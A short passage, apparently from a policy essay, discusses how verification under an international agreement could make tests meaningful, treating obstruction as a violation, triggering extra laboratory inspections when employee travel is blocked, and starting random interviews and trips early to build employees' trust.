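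These tests would be more useful if failing them had consequences. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that inspectors could respond to unclear evidence with more intensive checks. If officials blocked an employee's trip, inspectors could then carry out extra inspections at that employee's laboratory, even if nobody could prove why the trip was blocked. The treaty body could begin random interviews and trips as soon as the agreement took effect, before anyone had a violation to report. This would let employees see colleagues travel abroad, speak privately and return to their jobs before deciding whether to take the risk themselves.
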